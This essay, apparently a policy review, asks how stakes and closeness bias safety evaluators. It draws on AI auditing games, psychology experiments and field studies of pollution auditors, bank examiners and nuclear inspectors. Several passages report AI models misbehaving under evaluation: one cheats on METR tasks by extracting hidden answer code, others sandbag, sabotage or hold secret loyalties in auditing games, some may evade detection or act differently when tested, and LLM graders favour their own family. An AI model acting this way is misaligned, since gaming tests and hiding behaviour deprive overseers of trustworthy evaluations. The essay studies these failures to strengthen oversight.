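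METR tried to measure the model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The difficulty was that the model cheated. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

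- Counting cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40.
- Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise put the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's scores.

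White-box access might not have fixed the measurement, because METR needed tasks that the model could not cheat on and enough long ones to measure a very capable model. METR did want deeper access to help explain changes in how often models misbehave. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company, and METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI had noticed them. If a later model shows far fewer such incidents, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test before release cannot distinguish the two without deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse ones.

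### Expertise, context and incentives

The experiments vary access much more carefully than the other things an evaluator brings, but some incidentally show how much skill matters. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could write its own text for the model to continue did no better than one that could only chat, and it never used this tool in two thirds of its attempts. When the agent had a second model to write varied inputs, its success rate rose to 58%. Its access was the same in both cases, so the whole gain of about 23 points came from using that access better. This gain was larger than the average gain from any white-box tool.

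In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 human auditors tried to make a model misbehave with and without AI assistance. The assistance raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%. It also seems to have made them less careful later on, when they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes.

Anthropic tested its own auditing procedures in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An Anthropic researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits identified all five correctly within two hours, starting from about 2,100 transcripts that an automated auditor had produced. The automated auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of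 transcripts hid the clearest examples.

This compares a person with a machine, not an insider with an outsider. The task was also far easier than the British one because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. To measure how much the auditor's years at Anthropic helped, someone would have to give the same transcripts to an equally skilled outsider.

Other results also hint that context matters. The British blue team thought the model Yew was 95% likely to be sandbagging, but Yew was an honest model, a padded copy of the team's trusted reference model. The rules barred the team from working out where the models came from. Someone who knew how Yew had been built would have cleared it at once. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors could not detect models secretly loyal to a particular person or group until they knew whom the models favoured, and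 even then some ordinary models looked loyal too. Automated auditors may also depend on context. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what they draw out of a model can depend on the context they receive.

We can learn almost nothing about incentives from the games, because none of them varied what an auditor stood to gain or lose from a bad result. In Anthropic's test of its own procedures, the auditor worked for the company that had made the models, but success still meant finding the right answer, as it did in the other games. The games are therefore a fair test of the detection rate under favourable conditions, but they don't measure the reporting rate. The rules may still have affected what people reported. The British blue team could win only by putting at least 90% on a sandbagging model, so Taylor and colleagues think it probably overstated its confidence to improve its chances.

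## Experiments on how a stake in the outcome changes expert judgement

Unlike the auditing games, experiments on lawyers, accountants and forensic psychologists vary whose side people are on while handing everyone the same evidence.

Most of these experiments test for motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one has reason to want, usually without noticing. Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes the wrong answer they give. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, argue that self-interest tends to work quickly and automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate effort. They borrow the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of people asking "Can I believe it?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" of an unwelcome one. An evaluator might accept a reassuring test score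 at once but rerun the test after an alarming one, and feel they were careful in both cases.

The difference matters because the usual remedies, such as fines for false reports or protection for people who publish bad news, are aimed at people who know what they have found and might lie about it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) attributes auditing failures to "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

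Researchers can distinguish lying from motivated reasoning by asking experts for a private answer and paying them for accuracy. An expert who was lying should then give their real judgement, while one whose reasoning was motivated will repeat the biased answer.

### Reading a case after learning one's side

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of students negotiate over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a car driver. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to settle and paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without a settlement. Some students learned which side they were on before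 reading the testimony, and the others only after reading it and guessing the award.

About 28% of the pairs who knew their sides before reading the file failed to settle, compared with about 6% of the pairs who learned their sides afterwards. Everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated, so the difference must come from having read the file as a plaintiff or a defendant.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their side early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, which seems generous. Another limitation is that the participants in the original experiment were students playing for a few dollars.

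*Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a larger classroom experiment on a related question. Spamann assigned 391 law students to argue for one side or sit as a judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing, then asked them who would win the real case. More than 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The student judges fell in between. Most of the students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier.

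These students gained nothing from predicting a win, so "motivated" may be the wrong word. Spamann prefers "role-induced bias", because earlier research found that the bias persists after people give up the role and, with it, any motive. People may build a coherent story from one side's arguments and then be unable to take it apart. If so, an engineer who moves from a product team to a safety team or an outside evaluator may keep their old conclusions even after selling their shares.

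### Auditors and private judgement

In the first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five short cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, a difference of a little under 0.4 standard deviations. Age and years of experience made no difference.

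The effect was modest, but the manipulation was very weak, since the "client" existed only in a sentence on a page. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice. However, the difference between the groups in the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items was not statistically significant.

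The professionals could have lied to please an imaginary client. To address this, a second experiment assigned roles to 112 members of the public, half as buyers and sellers of a fictional company and half as their agents. After advising their clients, the agents gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

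The agents knew that their role had some influence on them, but badly underestimated it. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment using the same company, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, although they could only gain by being accurate. It also made no significant difference whether agents had chatted with their client, sat beside them in silence or never met them. Agents who never met their client were on average $1.4 million off in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but with so few agents this could easily be chance. The experiments were too small to rule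 out that money or friendship matters, but they show that removing the financial stake is not enough to make someone neutral while they are still working for one side.

The agents had seen their client's valuation before giving their own, so some of the bias may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already heard. Moore and colleagues found that the agent's role still mattered after they accounted for the client's figure. An outside evaluator who starts from a company's own risk report is in a similar position, which is another reason to record a provisional view before reading it. But the evidence that this helps is mixed. The Big Four auditors who worked out their own answer before seeing the client's were no less biased than those who saw the client's first.

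### Forensic experts hired by one side

In the most realistic of the experiments, the experts thought they were doing a real job. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists $400 each to assess sex offenders' risk of reoffending. The experts received two days of training on two standard scoring tools, and returned some weeks later to score the same four offenders from court and prison records. Some were led to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. Each expert met a "lawyer", played by an actor, who hinted at more paid work in future (Association for Psychological Science, *Predicting Sexual Crime*).

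Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools.

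Expertise did not protect the participants from bias. They had professional qualifications, mostly doctorates, and had recently been trained on the tools. They also misjudged who was at risk. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie said that participants still thought other people were the biased ones after the team sent them their scores. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

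The experiment cannot separate the effect of the stake from the effect of what the actors said. They made slightly slanted remarks about offenders and risk, so the experts knew who was paying and had also heard that side's argument. There was no neutral group, so it is impossible to tell which side's experts shifted their judgements, or whether both did. The bias appeared in only some of the experts.

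Later attempts have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students judged whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. Some worked for the defence, some for the alleged victim's lawyer and some for the court. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence listed more points favouring the defence among the evidence that had most influenced them. The gap was small, about 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1, and only just significant. Otzipka and Volbert also report that Sauerland and colleagues produced the bias using letters from a hiring party, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not when they used the same letters.

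The mixed results make more sense if a stake biases experts mainly when the evidence leaves room for judgement. Otzipka and Volbert cite research by McAuliff and Arter, who found that experts in child abuse cases favoured the side that hired them mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. AI evaluations often leave a lot to the evaluator's judgement. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. An evaluator with a stake in a low estimate could have counted every cheating attempt as a failure and honestly defended that choice.

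### Disclosing the conflict

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that warning people about an adviser's bias can leave them worse off. Students guessed the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. The guessers and some of the advisers earned money for accuracy. The other advisers earned more when the guess was high, and only some of the guessers learned about this.

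Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate more. Once advisers have given a warning, they feel morally freer to exaggerate, and they expect the listener to discount what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

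The coin-jar experiment differs greatly from safety reporting because its advisers had no reputation to protect and could exaggerate knowingly, so it is partly about lying. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results disagree and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. When an adviser is sincerely biased, the listener has much less evidence to judge by.

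METR discloses its staff's social ties, so readers learn that there is a reason to doubt its conclusions, but not whether to discount them by 5% or by half. Disclosure is more useful to whoever appoints the evaluator, because they can choose someone else.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

Several of these researchers also tried to remove the bias, mostly without success. The best result comes from *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), which reused the motorcycle case with 49 pairs of business students. Half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

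| What researchers tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telling negotiators about the bias | No effect; they expected it in their opponent (Babcock and colleagues) |
| Listing weaknesses in one's own case | Failures to settle fell from 35% to 4% (Babcock and colleagues) |
| Reminding advocates to answer as neutral observers | No detectable effect (Spamann) |
| Paying for accurate private answers | Large bias remained (Moore and colleagues) |
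| Asking experts to consider evidence for and against | No effect in Sauerland's study (Otzipka and Volbert) |
| Scoring each piece of evidence against rival explanations | No significant effect (Otzipka and Volbert) |

The evidence for this success is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the groups were small. Nine of 26 negotiations failed in one group and one of 23 in the other. The instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the opposite, so the students may have just adjusted their guesses to follow the hint. Still, the exercise takes little effort, and a company could ask the team that favours releasing a model to write the case against release before anyone else sees its report.

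*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached the judgement than about what it was. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and those who have already committed themselves to a view mostly look for better ways to defend it.

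An internal team reporting to an executive with a launch date fails the most important of these conditions, because everybody knows which answer the executive would prefer. A reviewer who will have to explain their method to outside specialists comes much closer. So accountability can reduce bias, but it may increase bias in an evaluator who answers only to the company. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which auditors accountable to a client were more likely to issue a favourable report than auditors accountable to others in their own firm.

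### AI graders that favour their own family

The language model that marks a safety test may come from the same company as the model being tested. It has no financial stake in the result, but it can still be biased. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models including GPT-4 scored their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent, and when the researchers trained models to recognise it better, the preference grew.

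In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that prefer their own answers are right to do so, using mathematical, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Stronger models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was still prone to prefer its own answer. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this tendency.

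The more troubling result for safety testing is that this favouritism can extend to other models from the same company. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of nine AI judges with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 answers. After allowing for quality, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored both their own answers and those of their companies' other models too highly. A company that uses last year's model to grade this year's could therefore get flattering marks without anyone intending it. This would add to any shared blind spots, since a grader can notice a fault and still mark it leniently.

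These experiments mostly measured whether an answer was good, while a safety grader usually has to decide whether it was dangerous or dishonest. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect shouldn't be assumed to carry over. But the bias is much easier to check for in a model than in a human auditor, whose career can't be rerun with a different employer. An evaluator can give the same transcripts to graders from several companies and have people mark a sample.

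### From the laboratory to an AI company

The stakes in these experiments were much smaller than those at an AI company, where staff may hold equity worth far more than a $400 fee. It is unknown how bias grows as stakes approach this size. Moore and colleagues found that a fixed fee produced about as much private bias as payment by results, which gives little support for assuming that bias at AI companies is far larger. But their sums were a few dollars, and no experiment has randomly assigned people shares worth millions.

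Career stakes are somewhat closer to what the experiments tested. Murrie's experts heard hints of future work, and some of Moore's agents could earn extra business from their client. The prospect of extra business did not significantly change the agents' private valuations, but it changed their advice. Only 17% of the agents with this prospect endorsed the client's figure unchanged, compared with about half of the other agents. Most of the changes they suggested moved the figure further in the client's favour. They seem to have been showing how useful they could be. An evaluator hoping for another contract might similarly help a company improve its argument that a model is safe.

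Belief in a mission is the hardest stake to reproduce in a short experiment. Psychotherapy research offers a rough parallel, because researchers often test a treatment they already believe in. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* covered 240 trials and found larger effects for the favoured treatment when the researchers had this allegiance. The odds ratio was 1.31 times as large (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). This is only a correlation. Researchers may come to believe in a therapy because it works, or deliver it better because they believe in it.

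Real evaluators also choose their employers, which experiments with random assignment don't capture. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Most would work for either side, 9% would work only for the defence, and none would work only for the prosecution. Those who would work only for the defence tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly. Similarly, someone who thinks it reckless to build frontier models is unlikely to apply to a company that builds them, and may well apply to a nonprofit that warns about them. The experiments would then understate how much insiders' and outsiders' judgements differ, and outsiders' judgements would also need checking for bias.

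## Field studies of inspectors and auditors in other industries

Economists have occasionally managed to assign real inspectors at random, with real fees and penalties at stake. The best example comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to pay for audits of their own pollution.

### Factories that picked their own auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose an audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that seemed reasonable as written. Audit teams needed technical qualifications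 and had to renew their certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Nobody trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but honest measurement at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), a group of industrialists sued in 2005 to end the programme, partly because the board had never used the reports. In 2010 the court kept the programme and ordered the board to start using them.

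Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a two-year treatment with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
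- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks", re-measuring a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

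Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants still under the old system. The figures below follow from the published estimates.

| Readings above the legal limit, per 100 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the back-checks | 44 | 39 |
| According to the auditors | 16 | 33 |

Under the old system, the auditors reported roughly a third as many violations as there were, and under the new one more than four fifths as many. Very few studies in any industry measure the quality of an evaluation this directly. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while the back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range.

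Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants that still chose and paid them, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives this as a 28% reduction. The cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Honest audits had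 this effect because the board was willing to punish plants. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but nobody randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without back-checks leaves room for bribes, and even with back-checks, auditors who want to be rehired benefit from a reputation for leniency unless they are assigned at random. An AI company that lets a foundation pay its evaluator, but still picks the evaluator and can drop them, has adopted one of the four parts.

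The Gujarat auditors were mostly fabricating numbers, and presumably knew it. The trial is therefore strong evidence that incentives can raise the reporting rate, but it provides little evidence about the sincere bias that persisted in the laboratory even when people were paid to be accurate.

Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's research on a credit rating agency, a case closer to the internal teams of AI companies. The agency's surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its client-facing team, and the gap between the two teams' verdicts predicted later downgrades. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that distance from sales can make evaluators more accurate even when they aren't fully independent.

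### Inspectors who knew where to look

Alongside the audit trial, the same four economists ran an experiment on the board's own inspectors, who chose which plants to visit. The experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the inspectors had chosen.

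The researchers then used the results to estimate how the board picked its targets. Without the experiment's extra visits, the board inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but it might visit a plant ten times if it expected that plant to be among the dirtiest. In their simulations, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That ratio depends on a model of how plants and inspectors behave, so it is less certain than the experiment's finding that the extra visits had a weak effect.

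Random assignment worked well in one Gujarat study, which used it to choose who audited each plant. This removed the plant's influence over the auditor and sacrificed little knowledge. Random assignment worked badly in the other study, which used it to choose which plants to inspect, because the selection made no use of what the inspectors had learned. An AI regulator could assign evaluators at random and still let them decide what to test.

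Inspectors' hunches are an imperfect guide, however. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat board's information about pollution was still poor, though clearly better than chance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, on American workplace safety inspections, is more favourable to random visits. It attributes a 9% fall in serious injuries and illnesses over five years to randomly assigned inspections. It also estimates that inspecting where a statistical model predicted the most benefit would have averted 66% more injuries. An evaluation team with plenty of context might do well to reserve a few tests for places where it expects to find nothing, since otherwise it cannot learn what its hunches miss.

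### Banks after their supervisors moved away

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered American banks, does most of its daily supervision from field offices. Examiners at these offices can learn things that a bank's accounts leave out, but they may also grow fond of the bankers. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) tested which effect was stronger by looking at what banks did after the nearest office closed.

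The three economists traced the offices from 1984 to 2014 through old internal telephone directories. The OCC tended to close a small office when banking activity fell around a larger one nearby, and then merged the two. Closures were therefore not usually caused by trouble at the small office's own banks, which makes it fairer to compare those banks with others. In their summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), the economists report that the ratio of core capital to assets fell by 3.7% at affected banks, relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area. For a bank starting at 8%, that is a drop to about 7.7%. The affected banks reduced their capital by paying out cash, raising dividends by 10% more than unaffected banks did. More of them failed two to three years later. The effects were larger where the closure lengthened the examiners'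 drive.

*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) examined office closures by three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. It compared banks whose local regulatory office had closed with banks in the same county supervised by a different office. The affected banks increased their lending by 6–10%, mostly in riskier categories, and set aside less money for bad loans. Those whose office closed before the 2008–09 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it.

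Capture may still have been present in both cases. The studies measure the net effect of closeness, and examiners who were somewhat too friendly could still have done better than unfamiliar ones two hours away. Lim and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and others on banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting. The state examiners were more lenient, apparently because they worried more about the local economy. Lim and colleagues also describe a natural experiment on the loss of context, studied by Kandrac and Schlusche. When a regulator of savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, most of its examiners quit, and the institutions they had supervised became riskier.

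In these studies, though, "close" means a short drive away. Lim and colleagues deliberately chose small community banks, whose examiners travel to them rather than work on site. Distance may have reduced the amount of supervision as well as its quality, if examiners with longer journeys made fewer visits.

### Auditor tenure and mandatory rotation

Financial auditors often stay with a client for decades, so accounting researchers have been able to study when familiarity starts to do harm. On average, the early years look worse. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, found lower-quality accounts in an audit firm's second and third years with a client than in its fourth to eighth. They found no decline after nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was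 more likely in the first three years, with no sign of an increase under long-serving auditors.

A new auditor doesn't yet know which of the client's figures usually look odd, or whom to ask about them. But companies in trouble may be more likely to change auditors, which would make new auditors look bad however well they worked. Compulsory rotation partly avoids this problem because companies must change auditors on a fixed schedule.

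Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, for most of that time after nine years. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) divided the nine years into three terms and found the most cautious accounts in the last, when the auditor could no longer be reappointed. The condition V > p × A would predict this, since A shrinks as the end approaches. But auditors also knew the client best by then, so the Italian pattern cannot separate the benefit of having no reappointment to lose from the benefit of experience. A rotation rule then removes the auditor when both benefits are greatest.

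A less disruptive option is to replace the audit partner but keep the firm, which retains the files and the junior staff who know where everything is. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied this in China using records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more common in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner may have required more corrections because a colleague would soon see the work. But rotating partners still leaves the new partner dependent on the same client's fees.

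Lawmakers have mostly chosen the cheaper option of rotating partners within a firm, or set a long limit before companies must change firms. The United States makes lead audit partners rotate after five years, and the European Union generally makes listed companies change firms after ten. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the American securities regulator argued for compulsory rotation when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone would have achieved less than they hoped. Its old system already limited an audit firm to three years at each plant, but auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings because the next firm also had to please the plant to get the job.

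### Examiners with a desk in the bank

AI companies that admit embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to bank supervisors. Large American banks have had resident examiners for decades. The OCC's programme dates from the 1990s and was meant to monitor management closely, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*, but many people came to think it led to regulatory capture.

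The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the world's largest banks. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to find out why its supervision had fallen short. Beim interviewed dozens of employees in 2009, on the understanding that the results would stay secret. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that he found the institution too deferential to the banks and too risk-averse. Its examiners were also afraid to contradict their bosses, who often watered down findings to reach an institutional consensus.

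Sending the examiners to another bank would fix only the first of these faults, because an examiner who still judges the bank objectively can still have a finding dropped in a meeting at head office. Beim advised hiring experts who were unafraid to speak up, and then encouraging them to do it.

The New York Fed did hire new specialists. One of them, Carmen Segarra, joined in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and was dismissed after seven months. Segarra, who had secretly recorded meetings, alleged that superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that this was why it had dismissed her, and a court threw out her lawsuit. At *Senate Hearing 113-570*, held after the recordings were released, Dudley and Beim both testified, and the chairman said it seemed to be "back to business as usual" at the New York Fed. This testimony shows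 how a resident team can fail, but it covers only one institution and offers no comparable group of non-resident examiners, so it can't establish how often such failures occur.

The OCC had meanwhile asked outsiders to review how it supervised large and midsize banks. A small team of current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, with a former International Monetary Fund staff member, wrote the review (OCC, 2013). Wall Street on Parade's *Examinations of Wall Street's Biggest Banks Come Under Foreign Microscopes* (2014) quotes its two objections to resident teams. Some examiners stayed with one bank for many years and might "get stale and become too familiar" with its middle managers. Resident examiners at one bank also talked less to those at others. A resident who knows one company well is then less able to tell whether what they see there is unusual.

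The reviewers wanted most residents moved to shared OCC premises. In its response, the OCC (2014) agreed to reduce their number over time and, in cities with more than one large bank, to move large-bank examiners to a different bank every five years. It also planned to have a group of 100 specialists comparing practices across banks, up from 21. Examiners who remained on site would keep unrestricted, real-time access to the bank's information systems. In a follow-up review published by the OCC (2016), the reviewers judged supervision more effective than three years earlier, but this was their impression, and they did not measure what banks did.

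The OCC's plan fits the office-closure studies fairly well, since examiners based across town can still know a bank in detail. An AI company could likewise give outside evaluators detailed access from their own offices, where they would eat lunch with other evaluators. Security is the main obstacle, because a company will be reluctant to open its most sensitive systems to people working outside its premises.

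### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went further than the bank supervisors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, expanding a small resident programme so that at least two inspectors worked full time at every nuclear power plant site. Specialists from regional offices visit to cover subjects the residents don't know well enough.

| | OCC resident examiners | NRC resident inspectors |
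|---|---|---|
| Employer | Federal bank supervisor | Federal nuclear regulator |
| Who pays | Banks, through fees the OCC sets | Mostly plant owners, through fees the NRC sets |
| Limit on a posting | Five years, in cities with several large banks | Seven years |
| Access | Real-time access to information systems and managers | The same access to the site as regular employees |
| What the agency can do | Fine a bank or order it to change its practices | Fine an owner or order a plant to shut down |

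Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require plant owners to give resident inspectors free office space and immediate access. They also forbid staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. A similar rule would be useful to evaluators of AI models, because some models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Banks and nuclear plants both pay for their own inspections. Industrial plants in Gujarat have also done so since 2015, when the state adopted software that assigns auditors at random and made plants pay a fixed price. The source of the money seems to matter less than whether the company can choose the inspector, bargain over the fee or stop paying. Banks have slightly more leverage than nuclear plants, which have only one possible regulator, because a bank can sometimes change its regulator by changing its charter. Lim and colleagues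 cite research by Rezende showing that banks that switched got better ratings from their new regulators and also failed more often.

An embedded AI evaluator works on site, as a resident inspector does at a nuclear plant, but usually has no statutory right of access. A plant owner who shuts out a resident inspector breaks the law, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close the plant. If an AI company shuts out an evaluator, the evaluator may have a claim for breach of contract and can complain publicly if the contract allows it.

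It is hard to say how well resident inspection works in nuclear power, because every American plant has resident inspectors, which leaves no comparison group. The seven-year limit on their postings is an administrative compromise between giving inspectors time to learn a plant and keeping them from getting too close to its staff. No experiment has compared it with a limit of five or ten years.

### When a second party can repeat the measurement

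The Gujarat reform depended on back-checks. A college could take its own readings from the same chimney about ten days later, and an auditor whose readings were consistently far below the college's faced consequences. Bank supervision is harder to check, but banks eventually fail or survive, and there are enough of them to measure how often they fail.

Parts of an AI evaluation are easier to check than emissions from a chimney. A company can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same system. The second team could also re-mark a sample of old transcripts without knowing the original scores. Both checks can be done without a new theory of AI risk, and they would expose an evaluator who invented results or skipped the work.

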